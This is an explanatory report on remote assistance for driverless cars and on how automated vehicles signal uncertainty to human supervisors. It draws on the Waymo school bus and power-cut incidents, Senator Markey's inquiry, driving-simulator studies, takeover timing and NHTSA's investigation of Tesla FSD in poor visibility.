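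Other companies divide the work differently. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres the car proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's agents can also drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions concerning unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% in early 2026, after the software got better at changing lanes and going around things.

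That change shows why a fixed rule about when to ask goes out of date. As the software improves, *p* falls below the threshold for more kinds of scenes, and asking about those scenes no longer helps.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video and other records to reconstruct what happened next. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

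The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four human-driven cars passed the bus before the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it. The software therefore did better than those drivers until it received help.

The cause of the wrong answer is not yet known. These findings, which the NTSB released in March 2026, are preliminary, and its investigation was still open in early September. When the investigation began, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months. The safety engineer Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected a final report after 12 to 24 months.

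Even without knowing the cause, one can ask what the car should have done with the answer. Suppose the car had put the probability of active signals at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

A car that combined the two sources in this way would have stayed put, since a one-in-three chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high a risk to take to save half a minute. A second "No" from an agent who judged independently would lower the probability to about 2.4%. If both agents relied on the same unclear picture, the probability would fall much less.

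These numbers are invented, and the car's actual confidence is not public. If it was close to 50%, one "No" would have brought the probability down to 5%. But one possible mistake was so much worse than the other that the car had little reason to move even then. A wrong "Yes" would have caused a short wait, and the car could have kept watching the stop arms until they folded in. The asking rule compares only acting and asking, and leaves out the option of staying put when that is safe.

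Waymo's cars had also passed school buses without wrong advice from a remote human. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, a software release from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because their software calculated that they were in its way. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and counted 12 related citations. The January incident happened after that correction and involved a human error instead.

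On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents under review came after the date Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The number of later incidents that involved remote advice is not public, so the incidents don't yet show whether the software or the remote helpers were the larger problem.

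### The power cut in San Francisco

Many cars can get stuck at once if they ask for help faster than agents can answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car would sometimes ask an agent to confirm before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

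In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some Waymo cars had stopped in intersections and live lanes, and some were blocking each other. He argues that a car that only pauses in traffic while it waits for help has not reached a minimal risk condition. By his reading of the SAE levels, such a system would arguably belong at Level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over, rather than Level 4. Before Waymo published its explanation, he also suggested that poor handling of the queue could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would.

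### Why staffing for ordinary days fails

Ordinary requests have unrelated causes, such as a delivery van or a fallen branch, so they are spread over time. Suppose each of Waymo's 3,000 cars needs one answer an hour and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents are busy. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about 5, the square root of 25. With a staff of 70, all the agents would practically never be busy at once.

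The same staff can give 70 × 120 = 8,400 answers an hour, or 2.8 per car. A power cut can push demand above that limit because it puts hundreds of cars in the same situation at once. The cars also run the same software, so a scene that triggers a request from one is likely to trigger requests from the others. Because these requests aren't independent, the square-root calculation no longer applies, and a reserve that would be comfortable for independent requests may be far too small.

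Suppose every moving car now needs an answer four times an hour and stops until it gets one. The fleet initially sends 12,000 requests an hour, 3,600 more than the agents can handle, so the queue grows by one car per second. A waiting car sends no new requests, which eventually stops the growth, but only when so many cars are standing still that the rest send just 8,400 requests an hour:

moving cars = 8,400 / 4 = 2,100

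The other 900 cars are stopped, and each request takes an average of 6.4 minutes. At 12 requests an hour, only 700 cars would be moving and 2,300 stopped.

This example doesn't reconstruct the day in San Francisco, because the power cut affected only one of the several cities where Waymo operates, and Waymo has published neither its request rate nor the time an agent spends on each answer. If an answer took 10 seconds, capacity would be 8.4 requests per car per hour. But some of the 70 agents belong to a team that deals with collisions and the police, and agents can take only requests they are certified to handle, so well under 70 may be available for traffic lights.

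The fleet has also grown, reaching 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). With the same 70 agents and 30-second answers, the limit would be 1.9 requests per car per hour. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling and says it adjusts staffing to projected demand. That should be enough for ordinary days, but projections based on ordinary days are little help in predicting a power cut.

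### Asking less when the queue is long

Having the cars ask fewer questions when help is scarce is cheaper than hiring enough agents for the worst day, because most of those agents would be idle on every other day. In the asking rule, a longer wait raises *C*, which raises the threshold for asking. In the traffic cone example, a wait of 6.4 minutes instead of half a minute would raise the threshold from 2.5% to 8.4%. A car with a 5% chance of being wrong should therefore ask on a normal day but act without asking during the power cut. The true threshold would be even higher, because each request also makes other cars wait longer.

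Waymo's cars followed a confirmation procedure from the early days of the service, when the fleet was small. After the power cut, the company said it would send all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Sending the same information to every car replaces hundreds of separate questions, which is a good remedy when many cars are uncertain for the same reason. Waymo also said it would revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

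The remedy covers dark traffic lights but not other events that could make many cars ask for help at once, such as a flood, a faulty map update or a mobile network failure, which would also stop any answer from arriving. Cars need a fallback that doesn't depend on a reply, such as waiting a fixed time, then leaving the intersection and parking. Agents can also deal first with cars that are blocking others, since freeing one may release several.

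A car that asks for help less often also relies more on its own perception. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that crosses dark intersections more decisively has to recognise an officer telling it to wait. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet in November 2026 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which suggests that they could not always recognise such an officer.

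### What the companies disclosed to the US Senate

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that none of them would say how often their vehicles ask for help. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). May Mobility called its figures confidential and said they could mislead because companies measure them differently. Waymo argued that the number is not material because its cars resolve most requests without an answer.

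Waymo's objection is reasonable for requests that the car withdraws, but it doesn't apply to those that an agent answers. The rate of answered requests determines how much staff a fleet needs and how many failures human error can add. Waymo's cars drove over 4 million miles a week in early 2026. If they received one answer per 100 miles and 1% of answers were wrong, agents would give about 400 wrong answers a week, compared with about 40 at one answer per 1,000 miles. Outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the actual one.

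The companies were more open about network delays. The table gives the one-way delay between vehicle and agent, in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | |
| Nuro | 200 | |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | |
| Zoox | | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office warns that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance. A difference of 100 milliseconds hardly matters for a stationary car when the agent takes several seconds to think. The worst delay for a car that needs advice is its wait in the queue, which the table doesn't include.

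Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company in the inquiry used agents abroad. Knowledge of local traffic law could well affect *q*, particularly for questions about school buses. However, the agent who gave the car in Austin the wrong answer was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second can't explain the mistake if the stop arms were already out when the car sent its question.

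All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. As Markey's office points out, the Austin incident casts doubt on this. It also suggests that a car can check some kinds of advice more easily than others. A car can reject a suggested path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But when a car asks a question because it can't interpret its sensor data, rejecting a wrong answer is much harder. Such answers need a separate safeguard, such as a second agent or a rule that the car stays stopped near any school bus until the bus moves off.

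Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulators could learn more from the number of answers agents give per 1,000 miles and the share of those answers that are wrong than from the delays.

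## Telling a driver or operator how uncertain the system is

A driver or a drone supervisor has a harder job than a remote agent who answers a car's requests, because they must also decide whether to let the system continue when it has not requested help. They should rely on the system when it is reliable and intervene when it is not. Telling them how uncertain it is helps only if it makes them better at distinguishing these cases.

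### Trust that follows reliability

Suppose a car handles 95 of every 100 difficult situations correctly, and its driver trusts it to be right 95% of the time. His trust is calibrated to the car's average performance. But if he takes over in five of the 100 situations at random, he will catch an average of only 5 × 5 / 100 = 0.25 failures out of five. To catch more with the same number of takeovers, he has to trust the car less in the situations where it is likely to fail.

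Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, describe trust in automation using three terms from Lee and See. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the automation can do, and it has good resolution if it changes as that ability changes. It has good specificity if it distinguishes between parts of the system, such as lane keeping, which a car may do well in drizzle, and spotting a stopped lorry, which it may not.

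Designers can communicate uncertainty mainly through a continuous display or a takeover request. The display shows the current level throughout the drive, so the driver can decide how closely to watch the road. The request signals the driver to resume control. The display takes some of the driver's attention all the time, while the request takes none until it arrives but works only if the system detects its limits early enough. Many experiments combine the two, using the display to prepare drivers for the request. Neither helps if the system is wrong but estimates low uncertainty, because the display then shows that low estimate and the request never comes.

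### Numbers, icons, sounds and slowing down

| Form | What it conveys | How fast it reaches the person | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Fine differences | Only when they look, and then they must interpret it | Few drivers know whether 80% is bad |
| Written or spoken words | The reason, such as "sun in camera" | One to three seconds | Too slow in an emergency |
| Icon or colour | A few levels | At a glance | Useless to someone looking elsewhere |
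| Sound | Urgency | Well under a second | Doesn't explain the problem, and annoys if frequent |
| Vibration | Urgency, sometimes direction | Well under a second | Needs a suitable seat or wheel |
| The machine slows down | That something has changed | As soon as they feel it | Could also mean ordinary traffic |

Slowing down is the only way of signalling uncertainty that also gives the driver more time, and it does so whether or not the driver understands why the car slowed. A car takes 10 seconds to cover 200 metres at 20 metres per second, compared with 6.7 seconds at 30.

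Spoken warnings leave the driver's eyes free, but they take longer to deliver. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres during a three-second sentence, and the driver may not understand the sentence until the last word. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used an alarm of three beeps that lasted one second in total. A beep followed by a short phrase is a reasonable compromise, since the beep gets the driver to look up and the phrase gives the reason.

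Colour did best among visual forms in two online video studies, with 280 and 238 participants, by Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023). Showing the car's planned path increased trust, and showing the predicted paths of other road users made people feel safer. These results are opinions about videos. Also, a display that raises trust equally in good and bad conditions does not help anyone decide when to intervene.

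The position of a display also matters, because drivers who are reading or watching something may not look at the instrument panel. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) therefore compares three designs for drivers whose side task is projected onto a head-up display. The designs are meant to draw drivers' gaze back to the road, because they need to see the situation to understand it.

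### Driving simulators with an uncertainty display

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested one of the simplest displays, a schematic face that looked uncertain when the situation was unclear. It appeared in the instrument panel of a driving simulator. Drivers who saw it had a longer time to collision when the automation failed. (Time to collision is how long it would take to hit the obstacle if nobody changed speed, so a longer time is safer.)

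In 2013, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers seven bars, one for each level of the car's ability to keep driving. According to Kunze and colleagues' summary, drivers with the bars spent longer on other tasks and looked away from the road more than the control group, yet took over faster when they had to. Better resolution should have this effect, because drivers can save their attention for when the car needs it.

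In the two experiments, drivers trusted the automation more with Beller's symbol and less with Helldin's bars, although both displays improved takeovers. A trust rating alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because whether lower trust is good or bad depends on whether the driver had relied on the car too much or was already watching it closely enough.

Kunze and colleagues used a finer scale and measured more of its effects. Their 34 participants sat in a mock-up Land Rover in front of three screens. After 30 to 40 minutes of practice, they spent 20 minutes on a simulated British motorway, searching for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself. Fog limited visibility to one of four distances. For one group, the instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat that sped up as visibility fell.

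| Visibility | Displayed heart rate |
|---|---|
| 1,006 m or more | 50 beats per minute |
| 701 m | 80 |
| 396 m | 110 |
| 91 m or less | 140 |

The researchers chose a heartbeat because people struggle to recognise small differences between facial expressions. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the heartbeat sped up, in case the driver was looking at the tablet. The automation failed once during the drive and issued a takeover request, with a sound and a visual signal, 7 seconds before a collision.

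The drivers who saw the heartbeat display took over more safely, and their trust and gaze varied more closely with the fog. They also reported a higher workload and did worse at the search task. The workload matters because the main attraction of such a car is that the driver can do something else. A display that needs constant reading reduces that benefit, even in the long stretches when nothing is wrong.

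The size of the safety benefit is harder to establish. Each driver had one takeover in the main drive, so the comparison is based on 34 takeovers at most. If the groups were the same size, the difference between them had to be about one standard deviation of the variation between drivers for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. When small experiments find a statistically significant difference, they tend to overestimate its size.

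The heartbeat also matched the fog exactly, because the experimenters calculated it from the visibility they had set. A real display would show a network's estimate, with the errors described in earlier sections. The experiment therefore tested whether people can use correct information about uncertainty, but not whether a car can supply it.

### What a simulator can't show

The most serious limitation is how often the automation failed in the simulator. Kunze and colleagues included only one failure in the main drive, because repeated failures would be unrealistic, but they acknowledge that even one is too many. If a real car needs an unplanned takeover once in 100 hours, drivers in the simulator met failures 300 times as often, and they did so shortly after practising several emergency manoeuvres. A commuter who has driven for months without a takeover request may have stopped looking at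 the display long ago. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

On a real road, the display would also show high uncertainty on many foggy mornings when nothing went wrong. Drivers would learn that the display's fast heartbeat is harmless, much as people learn to ignore a monitor that often gives false alarms. A 20-minute test is too short for drivers to learn this. A simulator also can't reproduce the fear of a real crash, which could make drivers watch more carefully or freeze.

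### Ratings of trust and decisions to take over

People can also learn how reliable a system is by watching it. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed simulated driving videos to 42 students. Half first watched ten videos in which the car always succeeded, and half watched ten in which it always failed. Everyone then watched 20 more, in which the car failed 1, 4 or 6 times, giving accuracies of 95%, 80% or 70%. Each person saw all three accuracies, in separate sessions, without being told the figures.

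The students' stated trust adjusted quickly. In the group that had watched ten failures, average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 1.8 to 3.9 by the next video in the 95% session. In the group that had watched ten successes, it fell from 5.5 to 4.3 in the 70% session. Over the 20 videos, trust was highest at 95% accuracy and lowest at 70% in both groups.

The students' decisions did not show the same pattern. Each video paused for 9 seconds before the car acted, and the students said whether they would take over. A decision matched the outcome if the student took over before a failure or left a successful car alone. The share of matches did not differ significantly between the three accuracy levels, but it was higher in the group that had started with ten successes.

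Ayoub and colleagues conclude that earlier experience shaped what people did more than current accuracy did. But on their measure, a flat result could mean either that people ignored the accuracy or that some of them noticed when the car was about to fail. A student who never took over would have matched the car in 95%, 80% and 70% of the videos at the three accuracy levels, while one who recognised every coming failure would have matched it in 100% at each level. Some students may have noticed because the failures happened in fog, snow and other bad weather, which appeared in only three of the successful videos.

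Even so, the experiment suggests that a display shouldn't be judged by asking people how much they trust the car, because their ratings changed a great deal between sessions without a matching change in their decisions.

### When a stated accuracy should change the decision

Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested how people respond when a car announces its accuracy. In their experiments, a simulated car drove towards a junction and then gave spoken advice, such as whether to avoid possible traffic from the side. Participants pressed a key to accept or reject the advice.

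To work out the best decision, the researchers had first asked 315 people to rate possible outcomes on a scale from −10 to 10. Avoiding a car when the system rightly advised it scored 5.57 on average, and failing to avoid it scored −3.96. Carrying on when the road was clear scored 2.77, and avoiding a car that wasn't there scored 0.25. If the system says there is no need to avoid anything, and is right with probability *p*, the two choices are worth

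avoiding anyway: *p* × 0.25 + (1 − *p*) × 5.57

carrying on: *p* × 2.77 − (1 − *p*) × 3.96

The values are equal when *p* is about 0.79. At 60% accuracy, the driver should avoid the possible collision whatever the advice. At 90% or 99%, the driver should carry on if advised to. A change in the display from 90% to 99% would not affect that decision, but a change from 90% to 60% would reverse it. Advice to avoid a collision is worth following at all three levels.

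In an experiment with 54 people and no time limit, participants followed the advice significantly more often at 90% accuracy than at 60%, so they did use the number. But the share of advice they followed stayed below the stated accuracy. At 90%, that is a mistake by the ratings above, which favour following every suggestion. Someone with no other information who follows 90% of the advice at random will be right in

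0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases, compared with 90% for someone who always follows it.

With no time limit, participants took 3.5 seconds on average to decide. Another 54 people had to decide within a time limit. The table shows how far the value of their choices fell below the best possible value.

| Time to decide | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| No limit (three accuracies, other participants) | 15% |
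| 2.5 s | 24% |
| 1.5 s | 38% |
| 0.5 s | 49% |

People relied on simple rules when they had less time. They chose the cautious option more often when overtaking or picking a route, and followed the advice more often when the choice involved a collision. One participant said they had no time to think and pressed whatever the voice suggested. An accuracy figure is therefore most useful before an emergency, when the driver can still decide how closely to watch, while a clear instruction is better in the last second or two.

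The shortfall may exaggerate how badly people chose because it was calculated from other people's average ratings, and someone who fears a crash more than average could reasonably be more cautious. Participants also pressed keys in front of a monitor and never learned how their choices turned out. A real driver would take longer to steer or brake, and would find out about a mistake.

In a further test with eight people, the beeps sounded only in situations where earlier participants had tended to choose badly. They achieved 79% of the best possible value, compared with 41% when the beeps sounded every time and 29% with no beeps. However, the share of correct choices was only about 4% higher with selective beeps than with constant ones. One participant reported becoming indifferent to continuous beeping, which is a plausible reason to be selective, but eight people are too few to measure the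 benefit.

### How people read a language model's confidence

Operators increasingly get explanations in ordinary language, for example from a model that checks a robot's progress or proposes its next action. These explanations can include reasons, which a heartbeat signal cannot convey, but people also take fluent writing as a sign that it is correct.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the probability that a model assigned internally to its answer with people's confidence in that answer after reading the model's explanation. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

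When the researchers changed the wording to express doubt where the model's internal probability was low, people's confidence came closer to the truth. The usual wording had left out useful information about the model's uncertainty. Messages from a car to a remote agent can leave out the same kind of information. In the Austin school bus case, the prompt was a question about whether the signals were active, but its wording did not indicate how likely this was according to the car's software.

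People in these experiments could answer the questions at leisure, so the results are weak evidence about a driver who has three seconds to react. They are more relevant to someone supervising a warehouse robot or checking a drone's route before take-off. Developers of those systems should test the whole message, because a confident paragraph may influence the operator more than the calibrated probability next to it.

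### The time budget for a takeover

A warning that people understand can still come too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle in its lane when low sun starts to blind its cameras.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Glare appears, and the system recognises it | 2 s | 60 m |
| The system decides to alert the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
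| The driver looks up, understands and takes control | 3 s | 90 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m |
| **Total** | **10.5 s** | **240 m** |

The stationary vehicle must be at least 240 metres away when the glare appears. If the system takes 5 seconds to recognise the glare instead of 2, the required distance rises to 330 metres. A driver can't make up for the delay, because it occurs before the alert sounds.

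The 3 seconds for the driver is a realistic average. Zhang and colleagues cite average takeover times of 2.5 to 3 seconds from earlier research. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by a different group, led by Bo Zhang, drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or doing another visual task, and were faster when the situation was more urgent. But an average is a poor basis for a safety margin, because some drivers take much longer. If takeover times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for such data, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, one driver in 20 would need more than 5.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 8.

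If a takeover request comes 7 seconds before a collision, as in the heartbeat experiment, a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 210 metres from the obstacle. Braking takes 75 metres, which leaves the driver 4.5 seconds to respond. By the same distribution, about one in seven drivers would be too slow to stop, though some of them could still steer around the obstacle or hit it more slowly. In the thickest fog of that experiment, visibility was 91 metres, so a driver at this speed would not see the obstacle until 3 seconds before reaching it and would have to brake in response to the request, before seeing the reason for it.

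United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road in certain conditions. After asking the driver to take over, the car must keep driving while it waits for a response, and it must strengthen the warning after at most 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. It may start the manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, and it must deal with an imminent collision itself.

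At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in 10 seconds. The rule works only if the car can still perceive the road over that distance, so the system has to detect deteriorating conditions and issue its request while its perception is still good enough to drive.

The rule doesn't cover driver assistance, where a warning is only an extra aid to a driver who is already supposed to be watching, though drivers may not always do so.

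### Tesla's degradation detector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, using only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla started removing radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. This degradation detector should warn the driver in glare, fog or dust.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found in Tesla's responses that FSD had lost track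 of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

A late alert of this kind fails at the first two stages of the time budget. The driver may have been able to see the glare or dust, but would not have known how it affected the cameras. People have to learn from the car which conditions it can't handle, because haze that barely affects human vision may hide a vehicle from a camera, or the reverse.

In the fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, a car using FSD hit a pedestrian. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, but not the other six. NHTSA does not claim in its summary that the update would have prevented those three.

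The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in how it labelled its data had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The detector's failure rate also can't be calculated from the nine crashes, because the number of times it warned drivers in time is not public.

### The intervals NHTSA asked for

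In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last step before a recall. On 2 July it sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for almost every interval in the time budget, separately for each condition and level of severity:

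- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

It also asks how long before each crash the last alert came, what tests Tesla has done on drivers' reaction times, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all. The answers should show whether a typical crash happened because the detector was slow, the software held back an alert, or the driver had too little time to respond, and each of these problems would need a different fix.

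In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. The change could be justified if the old detector often raised the alarm in harmless conditions, because drivers would have learned to ignore it. But a driver has to look at the screen to notice a silent yellow message, and drivers looking at their phones need the warning most. NHTSA has also asked for the detectors' counts of correct and false alarms, and how many correct alarms were lost, if any, when Tesla tried to reduce the false ones. Nobody outside the company can judge whether the quieter alert was a sensible trade without this data.

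The letter also quotes Tesla's statement on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a statement by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether such claims match what the system can do. Public claims are also a way of communicating uncertainty, and drivers may have read them long before the car displays a warning. In Ayoub and colleagues' experiment, ten successful videos were enough to change people's later decisions, so months of smooth driving and confident advertising could well outweigh a small yellow message.

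### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's website notes in smaller print that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On that view, the driver should notice fog or glare and take over without an alert. Musk defended removing radar by arguing that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. In April 2025, Tesla said that direct photon counting, which uses the cameras' raw light readings, had eliminated the glare problem. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or in which cars. Even if Tesla's claim is right, it does not cover dust or thick fog, which block light before it reaches the camera.

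Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. After a crash in mid-October, Digital Trends (2026) published a timeline that lists the engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, but no resulting recall. Whether the detector is legally defective therefore remains undecided.

None of the displays in this section can inform a sleeping driver, so the system also has to check that the driver is awake. In the October crash, a Tesla drove onto a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, although they had not confirmed that it was on. Tesla monitors drivers' attention mainly with a cabin camera, which, according to the owner's manual, doesn't do so when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

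In November 2026, Tesla began releasing a new version of FSD. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the cabin camera now works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but the monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles. The update also adds a live picture of the road and of what FSD plans to do. This could help an attentive driver notice a bad plan early. But in Colley and colleagues' videos, showing the planned path increased trust, so the picture could lead drivers to trust FSD too much unless it also shows when the cameras that supply it can't see.
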